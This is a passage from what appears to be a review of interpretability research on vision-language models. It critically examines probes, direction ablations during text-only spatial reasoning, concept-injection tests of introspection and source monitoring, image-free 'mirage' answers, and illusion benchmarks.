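A successful probe may have learned a shortcut. In a pilot experiment, Yoshida and colleagues got nearly perfect scores at certain positions because the probes responded to any colour there, without identifying the node in question. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without the node and training the probes to give a separate "not there" answer for them.

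A more general control is to shuffle the labels among the pictures and train the same probe again. The probe should then do no better than chance on new pictures. If it still does well, information has leaked from the training set to the test set.

How researchers shuffle the labels matters when some pictures are near-copies of each other. Watanabe and colleagues had four pictures for each of 17 angles and left out one picture at a time for testing, so the other three with the same angle were normally still in the training set. They could give each angle a random label shared by its four pictures. If the probe still predicted the labels of the left-out pictures, it could be learning 17 separate cases instead of a general relation between the vectors and the angle. It would be simpler to leave out all four pictures of an angle together.

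It is just as important to test the probe and the model on the same pictures, with the same possible answers and a similar mix of easy and hard cases. Researchers should also report how the probe does on the pictures the model got wrong, since overall scores can hide this. If a model is wrong on 40 of 100 pictures and a probe on 10, the probe must be right on at least 30 of the model's 40 errors. But if the probe is wrong on 35, it may be right on as few as 5 of them, and the encoder could then be the source of most of the model's errors.

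Researchers can check a probe near the end of the language model by running the same questions without the picture, which shows how much of the probe's score comes from the wording. Dan's comparison with pixel measurements similarly shows how much of the answer a probe could get from the picture without the model.

None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe finds, and removing decodable information sometimes leaves the answers unchanged. In the example of the line and the dots, researchers could test whether the model uses the angle by shifting the vectors at the language model's input as if the line were steeper or flatter. If the model's answer moved up or down the column to match, the model would be using the angle, even though it still named the wrong dot.

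## Removing visual directions during text-only reasoning

Ablating visual directions can test whether a model uses visual representations even when its input contains no image. The umbrella study did not answer this question because it did not examine the models' internal vectors.

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked multimodal models text-only questions and removed the direction that separates text from images in the models' vectors. If the models got worse at spatial questions but not logic questions, they had probably been using something that vision training had introduced or strengthened. The researchers call this "vision-shaped thinking". They leave its format open and don't claim that the models form picture-like images.

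### Finding a direction and removing it

The method starts with the average text vector and the average image vector. The direction v is the difference between them, scaled to a length of 1. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, and that the averages are (5, 4) for text and (1, 1) for images:

v = (μ_text − μ_visual) / |μ_text − μ_visual| = (4, 3) / 5 = (0.8, 0.6)

Now take a vector h = (3, 1) from a run on a text question. Its component along v is h·v = 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. The ablation subtracts a share α of that component:

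h − α(h·v)v = (3, 1) − 1 × 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8)

With α = 1, the result has no component along v, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged. With α = 0.5, the result is (1.8, 0.1), which keeps half of the component along v.

Vectors in Chameleon-7B have 4,096 numbers, so the ablation removes one direction out of 4,096 at every token, in whichever layers the researchers choose. Chameleon has one vocabulary for words and pieces of images, and the researchers averaged the vectors of its entries. For most of the other models, they averaged each layer's vectors at text and image positions while the model processed both.

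The term "visual direction" is slightly too specific for v. It runs from images to text, so removing it also removes whatever marks a vector as text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chameleon's direction may carry broad information about images and text rather than anything specific to spatial imagery.

### Navigation and logic in Chameleon

In the main spatial task, navigate, a model reads a list of steps and turns and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. The main control task is to evaluate expressions such as "not (True and False)". Both come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the researchers used 250 questions for each.

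When they removed v at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, accuracy on navigate fell by 27.6 points and accuracy on the logical expressions rose by 5.6. They measure selectivity as the difference between the two changes:

selectivity = Δ_control − Δ_spatial = 5.6 − (−27.6) = 33.2 points

They call this a double dissociation. In the classical sense it is only a single one, because no second intervention does the reverse.

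The drop is also hard to interpret because Chameleon-7B got only 42.0% of the navigate questions right before the ablation. These are yes/no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. After the ablation, the model scored 14.4%, far too low for a model that had lost only its spatial ability and was guessing. If Chameleon guesses whenever it gives a valid answer, it would score 42% by giving valid answers to 84% of the questions, and about 14% by giving them to 29%. The ablation might therefore have made the model give valid answers less often without affecting any spatial ability.

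The intervention didn't stop the model from giving yes/no answers in general, though. In a related run, accuracy rose from 21.3% to 46.0% on a puzzle about who is telling the truth, which also has yes/no answers. Zhang and colleagues say that changes on such tasks partly reflect shifts in how the model answers, and they base their strongest claims on other experiments.

The size of the effect also varied between experiments. Repeating the layer 5 ablation in another experiment, where the starting score was 47.2%, lowered the navigate score by 13.2 points instead of 27.6.

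### Ten configurations

The study covers ten configurations from six model families. In the table, the four Qwen models are tested on different tasks from the rest. Their spatial task is about coloured objects, and their control task is the puzzle about who is telling the truth.

| Model | Layers | α | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 5 | 1.0 | 33.2 |
| Chameleon-30B | 12–23 | 1.0 | 33.2 |
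| Emu3 | 0–7 | 0.5 | 20.8 |
| Liquid | 27 | 1.0 | 21.6 |
| BAGEL | 21–27 | 0.5 | 16.8 |
| Janus-Pro | 22–28 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 3 | 1.0 | not given |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0–8 | 1.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0–15 | 1.0 | 92 to 118 (interval only) |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 6–18 | 1.0 | not given |

For the two models without a figure, the researchers report only that random directions had much less effect.

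The ablation can reduce accuracy on the control task even when the selectivity score is positive. Emu3's accuracy on navigate fell from 41.6% to 0%, so its selectivity of 20.8 means that its accuracy on the control task also fell by 20.8 points. In BAGEL, the same ablation cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 53.6 points. The researchers count this as a limit on their claim, and it is a serious limit because few of BAGEL's spatial scores fell as far.

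The Qwen results also depend on which spatial task is used. Accuracy on Navigate, which involves following steps and turns, hardly changed in Qwen3-VL 8B. In the 32B model, it rose by 39.3 points in one experiment and fell from 70.7% to 57.3% in another. If the direction carried spatial content in general, removing it should lower accuracy on Navigate too.

Janus-Pro's results are easier to interpret because the model could do the task. In a run over 27 tasks, removing the visual directions lowered its accuracy on navigate by 28.7 points, from 81.3% to about the level of guessing. Its accuracy on logical expressions fell by 7.3 points from 98.7%.

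### Random directions and equal energy

As a control, the researchers also removed random directions. In Chameleon-7B, none of 101 random directions was as selective as v.

This comparison isn't quite fair to the random directions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction usually captures a tiny part of a vector's energy, meaning its squared length. At layer 5, v captures about five times as much, after subtracting the layer's average vector. In a stricter control, the researchers scaled each random removal so that it took away as much energy as v did. They did this for layers 0 to 7 of Chameleon-7B with 20 random directions:

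z = (15.22 − (−1.88)) / 3.56 ≈ 4.8

Here 15.22 is the selectivity of v, and −1.88 and 3.56 are the mean and standard deviation for the random directions. None of the 20 random directions came close to v in selectivity, so the effect depends on which direction is removed, not just on how much is removed. But the researchers matched energy only in the Chameleon models. In another run with the same layers and α, the selectivity of v was 32.0, about twice as high.

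The effect also depends on the layer, since removing v at layer 20 changed the navigate score by only 0.8 points. Removing it at layer 5 lowered the score by 13.2 points. Adding v back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of those points, but this result is less informative because adding random directions recovered 6.8 on average.

Strengthening v in the early layers, instead of removing it, also hurt navigation. A 30% increase lowered the navigate score by 15.3 points and barely changed the logical expressions score. If v carries useful spatial content, strengthening it might have improved navigation. The researchers suggest that it didn't because the model already uses this content fully, but navigation may just be sensitive to any disturbance along v.

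### The same directions in text-only models

If vision training created the dependence on v, a text-only relative of the model shouldn't have it. When Zhang and colleagues removed Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, its score on the navigate task fell by only 2.0 points. They conclude that multimodal training introduced the effect.

This comparison can't support that conclusion. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains that Chameleon largely follows the design of Llama 2 but was trained from scratch, so the two models have similar architectures but unrelated weights. Nothing makes separately trained networks store the same information in the same direction, so Chameleon's direction should have little effect in LLaMA-7B, regardless of what vision training does.

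Two of the other comparisons are better than the study suggests. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, built BAGEL from Qwen2.5, and Chen and colleagues built Janus-Pro on DeepSeek-LLM, so both text-only models are real ancestors. Removing BAGEL's direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered its navigate score by 5.3 points, but the effect wasn't selective. Removing Janus-Pro's direction from DeepSeek-LLM had no more effect than removing random directions, which the study attributes to an "unrelated" backbone. Both results fit the idea that multimodal training introduced the effect, although long training may also have moved old information to new directions.

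In the Qwen family, the evidence points the other way. A direction from Qwen2.5-VL had a selectivity of 18.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained only on text. A direction from Qwen3-VL 8B reached about 34 points in the text model Qwen3-8B, compared with 30.0 in Qwen3-VL 8B. Zhang and colleagues infer that multimodal training amplified and "purified" something already there, because the ablation also lowered the text model's scores by about 5 points on every task. Purification is plausible, but selectivity was lower in the multimodal model, which isn't amplification. A model that has never processed an image can evidently depend on such a direction, so the dependence alone doesn't show that the direction's content came from vision.

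### Rotation, folding and perspective in words

Navigate is a narrow test of spatial imagery, so the researchers also wrote text versions of classic psychological tests: mental rotation, paper folding, and working out what someone in another position sees. They added items from SPACE, a benchmark that *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) introduced. All the questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

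Because scores near 25% have little room to fall, the researchers excluded any result with a starting score below 35%. They made one exception, marked with an asterisk:

| Task | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation, easy | 32.0% → 19.3%* | 78% → 23% |
| Mental rotation, hard | excluded | 61% → 15% |
| Paper folding, easy | 79.3% → 30.7% | 89% → 50% |
| Paper folding, hard | excluded | 36% → 31% |
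| Perspective taking, easy | 59.3% → 27.3% | 54% → 32% |
| Perspective taking, hard | 68.7% → 26.0% | 62% → 36% |
| SPACE mental rotation | excluded | 43% → 26% |
| SPACE perspective taking | 49.3% → 27.3% | 59% → 33% |
| SPACE form board | excluded | excluded |

Chameleon-7B, which produced the main result, doesn't appear because it scored at or below chance on all these tasks. The evidence about mental rotation therefore comes entirely from the Qwen family, where text-only models also depended on the direction.

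Some of the drops in the table come from questions the model didn't finish. The share of questions that the 32B model answered within its word limit fell from 77% to 40% on mental rotation and from 89% to 50% on paper folding. Its accuracy on the easy version of paper folding also fell from 89% to 50%, so it may have correctly answered every folding question it finished, before and after the ablation. In that case, the ablation would have impaired its ability to report an answer or keep to the limit, but not its ability to work out the folds.

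Perspective taking doesn't have this problem. Both models still answered about 99% of the questions after the ablation, but their accuracy fell, in several cases close to chance. Ablating random directions changed the scores by no more than 4 points. This result is much stronger than the one with Chameleon because the models could do the task before the ablation and kept answering after it.

### Colours without places

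A further set of tests separates spatial content from visual content. In one, the model reads a description of a scene and recalls the colours and materials of objects, with no spatial relations involved. Removing the visual direction lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy from 100% to 96% and the 32B model's from 100% to 29%. Removing three random directions left the 32B model at 100%. So in the 32B model, the visual direction matters for recalling colours and materials even when the task isn't spatial.

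In another test, Qwen3-VL 8B had to keep track of the colours of objects as someone repainted them. The ablation reduced its accuracy from 100% to 79.3% after three changes of colour, and from 96% to 44% after twelve. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that spatial reasoning partly overlaps with keeping track of long sequences. Because the task is about colours, the drop could be due to either the sequence or the visual content. A version about changing passwords or bank balances would help separate the two.

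Sequence length can't explain all of the decline, since performance also fell on the perspective questions, which describe a single unchanging scene. But these results make "spatial" too narrow a name for what the ablation removes, which is partly why the researchers chose "vision-shaped".

### Generation and understanding in BAGEL and Janus-Pro

BAGEL and Janus-Pro encode images separately for understanding and generation, so each has two candidate directions, one from text and understanding tokens and one from text and generation tokens.

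In BAGEL, removing the generation direction had a selectivity of 16.8 points. Removing the understanding direction had a selectivity of −10.9 points, which could be due to chance. On simple questions from StepGame, a set of spatial puzzles in words, removing the generation direction lowered the score by 18.4 points and removing the understanding direction lowered it by 2.4. On questions that chain five spatial relations, the drops were 16.8 and 13.2 points, so the gap between the two directions shrank from 16.0 to 3.6 points with longer reasoning.

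The understanding pathway still seems to hold spatial information. A linear probe at layer 27 could tell whether the correct end point in navigate was ahead of or behind the start with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers also removed up to 32 directions at once, chosen to capture most of the variation in the difference between text and understanding tokens. However many they removed, this did not harm spatial tasks more than controls. They conclude that generation training compresses spatial structure into a compact direction, while the understanding pathway keeps it entangled with general abilities.

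BAGEL has two full sets of transformer weights, which exchange information through attention. Deng and colleagues explain that one set processes text and understanding tokens, and the other processes only generation tokens. A text-only question contains no generation tokens, so the generation weights never run. The ablation shows that a direction measured with the help of generation tokens matters in the part of BAGEL that handles text. It doesn't show that BAGEL sketches the scene with its image generator before it answers, as the word "pathway" might suggest.

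Janus-Pro uses one transformer for both understanding and generation, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but its results are less clear. In the run over 27 tasks, removing the understanding direction lowered the score on the navigate task by 24.0 points, nearly as much as removing the generation direction did (28.7). The understanding direction is also a poor measure of content because it mostly reflects a difference in vector length. At the start of the language model, image vectors were about eight times as long as text vectors.

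### When probes and ablations disagree

A direction can affect a model's behavior even if a probe can read little from it. At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL 8B, a probe on the causal direction distinguished navigate questions from logical ones with only 54.0% accuracy, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5% because the two tasks use different vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues propose three diagnostics for mismatches between probe and ablation results.

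Concentration is the share of a vector's energy that lies along a direction a:

concentration = average of (h·a)² / |h|²

The concentration is 9/10 for the two-number vector above. In Chameleon-7B at layer 5, it is only about 0.14%, yet removing v has a large effect, so a direction can matter even if it accounts for very little of the vector. In BAGEL, the generation direction has a concentration of 47 to 58%, but most of this comes from an offset that all the vectors share. Without the offset, the concentration is 0.4 to 3.2%.

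Alignment asks whether the direction that a probe can read is also the one the model uses:

alignment = |cos(readable direction, causal direction)|

A value of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers compare the text–image direction with the direction of greatest variation, which isn't necessarily the causal one, so their reported numbers don't quite measure what the formula defines. In BAGEL's understanding pathway, a probe along the text–image direction was about 73% accurate, but removing that direction had no selective effect.

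Semantic location is the question of which contrast reveals the direction that matters. In Chameleon-30B, seven ways of contrasting text with images revealed no such direction. A contrast between navigate and logical questions then gave a selectivity of 16.7 points. Later, the researchers passed real photographs through the model's image tokenizer and recomputed the text–image direction. Removing this new direction lowered navigate from 57.6% to 24.0% and left logical expressions at about 55%. The earlier text–image contrasts had failed because they estimated the direction poorly.

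This is a reason not to read too much into a null result, but searching through many candidates can also produce a success by chance. The researchers checked the contrast between tasks on five new tasks, where its selectivity was 6.3 points. However, the controls improved by 6.0 points on average while the spatial tasks barely changed, so the check doesn't show that the direction supports spatial reasoning beyond the task used to find it. The version from real photographs did better against random directions, none of which matched it.

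The three diagnostics describe mismatches after the fact more than they predict them. Selective directions were found at both low and high concentration, and semantic location is determined by trying candidates and keeping the most selective one.

Emu3's results show why the mismatches matter for locating failures. In 90.4% of cases, a probe correctly identified whether the end point was ahead or behind, while the model answered only 12 to 18% of the same navigate questions correctly. The researchers infer that Emu3 has the information but fails to use or report it. A score that far below 50% suggests trouble with answering. However, the probe worked best at the first layer, before the model could have followed many steps, so the probe may have relied on which words the instructions contained.

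### Looking for the reverse ablation

Turning the single dissociation into a double one would require an ablation that harms symbolic tasks but spares spatial ones. The appendices contain no such ablation, though two results come close.

Removing 16 understanding directions from BAGEL lowered scores on the controls by 32.3 points and on the spatial tasks by 19.7. There was also no crossover between these results and those for the generation direction, whose removal lowered scores on the controls by a similar 33.6 points in a separate run.

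In Janus-Pro, some pairs of tasks do show a crossover, where each direction's removal hurts a different task more. Removing the generation direction lowered the score on recognising geometric shapes by 16.0 points, while removing the understanding direction didn't lower it. On detecting sarcasm, removing the generation direction lowered the score by 2.7 points and removing the understanding direction lowered it by 20.7. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but not between the relevant families of tasks, because detecting sarcasm isn't symbol manipulation. Removing the generation direction also lowered the score by 24.0 points on a logic puzzle about ordering five objects, but by only 3.3 points on the same puzzle with seven. With 27 tasks to choose from, these crossovers could also be due to chance.

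### The missing pictures

Like the umbrella study, this one has no matched perception test, so we don't know whether the ablated models could still have answered the same questions about a picture. The perspective-taking result shows that two models depend on a particular direction when they reason about described scenes, but it can't show that imagery failed while perception still worked.

SPACE would make the comparison fairly easy, because it presents many of its tasks both as text and as images. Researchers could remove v from Qwen3-VL 32B while it does both versions of the perspective-taking task. They would also need to ask simple questions about the same pictures, such as what colour an object is, because removing v, which distinguishes images from text, might disrupt the processing of any image. If accuracy fell on both versions of perspective taking but not on the simple questions,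 the ablation would have damaged a transformation that seen and described scenes share. If accuracy fell only on the text version, v would matter specifically for building a scene from words.

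## Whether models can tell what they see from what they supply themselves

A model could pass both a perception test and an imagery test and still confuse what it saw with what it imagined. Suppose we show it a photograph of a cupcake, ask it to imagine a banana next to the cupcake, and later ask what was in the photograph. If it answers "a cupcake and a banana", it has recognised the cupcake and kept track of the banana, but it has made a source error by attributing the imagined banana to the photograph.

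Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring", from a 1981 paper by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, for the ability to tell perceived content from internally generated content. People need it when they try to remember whether they locked the front door or only thought about locking it.

A source error can look like an ordinary failure of perception. If a model describes a dog that isn't in the picture, its encoder may have mistaken a rug for a dog. Or the language model may have supplied the dog and reported it as seen, which a better encoder wouldn't fix. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what content the model supplied, so some insert that content into the model themselves.

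### Injecting a concept into a text model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used concept injection on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a direction for "bread", he recorded a model's internal vectors for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into it, added the direction to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

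A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, they made no false reports in 100 trials.

In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. When asked, all the models scored well above chance at naming the concept as a thought and copying out the sentence, so they could to some extent distinguish the concept from the sentence.

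In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) doubt that models can tell which concept was injected. They repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections but named at most 13.9% of the concepts. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concepts. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some guesses are right because the injection makes the concept's name more likely in whatever the model writes.

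Even tests of detection need careful controls. At one layer and strength where detection worked, the injections also made Qwen claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen answered yes more often to the real detection question, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detects something. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue more generally in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must rule out explanations based on cues in the input.

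Low success rates may be partly due to a lack of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a fine-tuned model detected injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of new concepts.

### Injecting a concept while the model looks at a picture

*Did I See It or Think It?* extends the method to six vision-language models. In each trial, the model receives a blank grey image or a picture of an object, and the researchers may inject an unrelated concept. The model then fills in three fields: what it sees, whether a thought was injected, and what the thought is. Because the picture and the concept vary independently, the answers show both what content the model has and whether it attributes that content to the picture or to an injected thought.

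The injection changes the vector h at each token of the answer:

h → h + α|h|v

Here v is the unit vector in the concept's direction, and |h| is the length of h. With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as h.

An answer counted as correct only if the model reported an injection, named the concept and didn't list it as something it saw. With a grey image, Gemma 3 27B answered correctly for 34.7% of 150 concepts. It made 3 false reports in 972 trials without an injection, and never reported an injection when the researchers injected a random direction of the same size.

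To measure how much of this was ordinary steering, the researchers kept the injection but asked Gemma for the first word that came to mind. It gave the exact word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about its thoughts. The comparison may understate steering, though, because a request for any word can have a default answer strong enough to hide a moderate push towards another word. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen gave "apple" a 97% probability when told to name a word.

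None of the other five models showed a reliable ability beyond the effect of steering itself. Qwen3-VL 8B reported 61% of the injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts, fewer than the 8.7% it named when asked for the first word that came to mind. LLaVA-1.5 couldn't follow that request, so its results have no baseline.

### When injected content passes for something seen

Gemma's success depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. These are the results with a grey image and the same injection:

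| Prompt | Correct thought report | Concept reported as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Without the sentence saying that thoughts are separate from the image | 10.0% | 65% |
| Asks about the injection before asking what is visible | 0% | 17% |
| Uses an introduction adapted from Lindsey's | 0% | 52% |

Injected concepts were also more likely to be reported as seen when the injection was stronger. With the standard prompt, Gemma never reported the concept as seen at α = 0.1, but did so in 51% of trials at α = 0.4.

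When an object was visible, the rate at which Gemma correctly reported injected thoughts fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, although it usually named the object correctly. With real photographs, the rate fell from 41.7% to 1.9%. With a reworded prompt, Gemma made the opposite mistake, reporting an injected thought for 93% of the object pictures when nothing had been injected. The "thoughts" it reported were associations with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

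Some of these errors could come from the answer form. A grey image gives the model nothing obvious to enter in the "seen" field, so it may enter the injected concept because that is the most likely noun. LLaVA's results fit this explanation, because its rate of correct thought reports rose from 6.7% to 16.0% when a real object could fill that field. Gemma's rate fell, so the form can't explain its difficulty with visible objects.

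The researchers also injected concepts into the image tokens, using directions computed from pictures. At layer 21, Gemma reported seeing the concept in 46.7% of trials and never reported it as injected. When the researchers injected strong random directions there instead, Gemma reported an injection in up to 46% of trials but reported no concept. Gemma could therefore detect a meaningless disturbance in the image tokens, but it treated injected concepts as part of the picture.

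It isn't clear that this should count as a source error, because the intervention is more like showing the model a faked photograph than making it imagine something. If the image tokens contain much the same information as they would for a real pizza, the language model has little basis for detecting that there isn't one.

Injected objects also appeared in ordinary captions, when the prompt didn't mention thoughts. For 108 photographs, the researchers chose an object that wasn't there and added its direction to the image tokens. Gemma then mentioned the object in 87% of its captions, and in none without the injection. When they asked Gemma directly whether the object was in the image, yes answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and random directions had a similar effect. A benchmark that asks only yes/no questions could therefore miss most of these errors. The experiment shows one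 way hallucinations could arise, but not how often they arise this way without injection.

### Withheld reports and source errors

When Gemma doesn't report an injected thought, it may have the concept available but answer "no", or it may have attributed the concept to the picture. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked for a direction that pushes the model's answer from "no" to "yes". In injection trials with 75 concepts, they subtracted the average vector of trials that leaned towards "no" from that of trials that leaned towards "yes". They then added this direction at layer 45 in trials with the other 75 concepts.

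With the prompt that asks about the injection first, Gemma reported 80% of injections, up from none, and 38.7% of its answers were fully correct. The researchers conclude that the model had been withholding a report. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey's, yes answers rose to 39%, but only 2.7% of the answers were fully correct, and Gemma still listed the concept as seen in 49% of trials. This looks like a source error, because making the model more likely to report a thought didn't change whether it listed the concept as seen or as thought.

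The evidence for a withheld report is weaker than it seems. With the standard prompt, the same direction produced false alarms on 83% of neutral images, so part of its effect is to make the model answer "yes". After a "yes", the next field requires a noun, and the injected concept is a likely choice. Researchers could test this by filling in "yes" without adding the direction and counting how often the model names the concept. They should also use more neutral images, since the false-alarm rate with the injection-first prompt comes from only 12.

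A patching experiment shows where a visible object interferes with thought reports. While Gemma looked at an object, with an unrelated concept injected at layer 37, the researchers replaced the vectors of all 256 image tokens with those from a grey image, from a chosen layer onwards:

| Grey image from | Correct thought report |
|---|---|
| The start | 34.7% |
| Layer 5 | 32.7% |
| Layer 15 | 33.3% |
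| Layer 25 or later | 0.7 to 2.7% |

The words must therefore pick up whatever suppresses the thought report between layers 15 and 25. After that, removing the picture comes too late.

With the late replacements, Gemma also reported the injected concept as seen in 69 to 77% of trials. The researchers suggest that the model already represents that it is looking at something, and the injection then supplies what it is. They didn't measure such a representation directly. The result shows that Gemma still uses the image tokens after layer 25, because replacing them that late changes what it reports seeing. Some visual information therefore enters after the window from layer 15 to 25, where the interference enters.

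### How closely an injected concept resembles imagery

An injected direction is a crude substitute for imagery. The direction for "umbrella" comes from a request to talk about umbrellas and is the same at every token of the answer. It doesn't specify the umbrella's size, its position or how its parts fit together, which a model must work out when it builds an umbrella from a D and a J.

The prompt also contains no record of where injected content came from. When a user asks a model to imagine a banana, the model can look back at the request to check the banana's origin. A model that mistakes injected content for something it saw might therefore still correctly identify content it was told to imagine.

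In an experiment in the appendix of *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma wrote a fixed sentence, such as "This is a photo of a dog", after an instruction either to imagine another object or not to think about it. Both instructions named the object and the output was the same, so neither the object's name nor the output could explain a difference between the two conditions. In layers 37 to 61, the vectors were closer to the object's direction after "imagine" than after "do not think" for 95 to 99% of the concepts. For an unrelated object, this was true in only 35 to 59% of cases. Lindsey found a similar effect when he told Claude models to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence.

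Instructed and injected content therefore share a direction, but that direction may be closer to the representation of a word than of a picture. At layer 37, directions computed from text produced correct thought reports in 34.7% of trials, compared with 4.7% for directions computed from pictures. The "imagine" instruction also moved the vectors towards the picture-based directions for 85 to 93% of concepts in layers 37 to 53. But a picture-based direction is an average over 256 image tokens, so it can't show whether the model represents the object's layout.

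Injected concepts don't always act like the model's own intentions either. When Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer, Claude's next reply described the word as an accident, but if he had also injected the concept "bread" beforehand, the reply described it as intended. In the visual version of the experiment, Gemma accepted a word that didn't match the picture in at most 1.3% of trials, even after an injection. Its answers probably depended mainly on whether the word matched the picture.

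A more natural test would make the model supply the content itself. Researchers could show it a picture of a cow, ask it to imagine the animal described in a riddle whose answer is "zebra", and later ask whether a zebra was shown, imagined or neither. The prompt wouldn't mention a zebra before that question, so the model couldn't answer just by finding the word earlier in the text. Researchers could also measure how the riddle changed the model's vectors, inject the same change without the riddle, and check whether the model gives the same answer.

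### Telling a picture from a caption

Models can be good at keeping track of sources when both are part of their input. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 models a picture with a caption that described something else, then asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. They calculated:

selectivity = share of answers from the requested source − share from the other source

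Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B came close to a perfect score of 1.

The labels marking the image and the caption helped but weren't the main cue. When Hua and colleagues swapped the labels, the three models they tested still drew on the requested source more often than the other. Removing the labels barely affected the accuracy of reports about the image, but accuracy for the caption fell to about chance. Image vectors differ so much from text vectors that a linear probe could separate them perfectly before the first layer of the language model. This may be why Gemma mistook concepts injected into its image tokens for part of the picture.

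The models' attributions can also be reversed. Hua and colleagues trained two vectors to make a model report the wrong source. Adding these vectors to the labels in the early or middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL 32B lowered selectivity to nearly −1.

This task doesn't test reality monitoring, because the model supplies neither the picture nor the caption. A model could do it perfectly and still report its own guess as something it saw.

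### Confident answers without a picture

Models sometimes answer questions about a picture they never received. Asked whether an X-ray shows a fracture, for example, a model might describe intact bones even though the prompt contains no X-ray. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) suggests that such "mirages" arise either because the model guesses from the text alone or because it forms a false representation of a picture and answers from that. Only the second would be a failure of reality monitoring in the usual sense.

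They also looked for signs of the same behaviour when the picture was present. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and non-mirage-like if it instead said it couldn't answer. On a set of radiology questions, linear probes of the residual stream distinguished the two with 75% accuracy in Ovis2.5 2B and 72% in Qwen3-VL 32B. A classifier that used only the text of the answers got 62% and 59%.

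These labels are unreliable, because a model that reads an X-ray correctly counts as mirage-like if it would have given the same answer without the picture. Probes that compared the model's vectors with and without the picture reached 96 to 97%. This score is less surprising because the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing the model's answers under the same two conditions.

The evidence for false pictures is indirect. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much a question's text helps Ovis find the right answer:

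PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

The average was 1.20 for a set of college-level questions but −0.41 for the radiology questions, so the text of the radiology questions made the right answer less likely. The researchers infer that mirages on these questions probably come from a false picture. But many radiology questions need only a yes or no, and a model can default to "no" without picturing anything. The researchers call the division into two causes a hypothesis. They also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the projector, so any false picture would have to form in the language model.

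### Illusions answered from memory

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model that answers "equal" may have compared the lines, or it may have recognised the illusion and repeated the well-known answer. Sun, Li and colleagues tested this in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) with VI-Probe, a set of 27 illusions. They altered each picture so that the usual answer became wrong, and made control versions without the parts that cause the illusion.

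A model had to answer both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly to score. If it ignored the picture, its scores on original and altered pictures couldn't add up to more than 100%, because any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Pictures | Original | Altered | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All illusions | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.2% |
| Their controls | 96.6% | 52.2% | 148.8% |
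| Size illusions | 98.4% | 2.0% | 100.3% |
| Size illusions, told to rely only on the picture | 14.1% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5 could often detect the difference in the controls, but it showed almost no sign of using it when the illusion was present. This is good evidence that it relied on a remembered answer instead of the picture. Memory doesn't explain every error, though. GPT-5 also failed on 48% of the altered controls, so about half of its errors on altered illusions might have happened without the illusion.

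The sums don't support Sun and colleagues' interpretation of the rise from 2% to 66% as evidence that GPT-5 can see the change once it stops relying on memory. After the instruction, GPT-5 got far fewer originals right, and the sum was still below 100%. The model may have switched from habitually answering "same" to habitually answering "different". The controls are better evidence of what it can see.

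Sun and colleagues also conclude that the cause is memory in GPT-5, competition between memory and perception in Claude Opus 4.1, and weak vision in the Qwen models. But on the illusions, none of the 15 models had a sum above 97%, so their different scores may reflect only how readily each answers "same". The controls separate the models better, with sums of 138% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 85% for Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The small Qwen model may not see the differences at all, but it also gave the same answer to both questions nearly half the time, so it may not have understood the questions.

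### Prior knowledge and altered pictures

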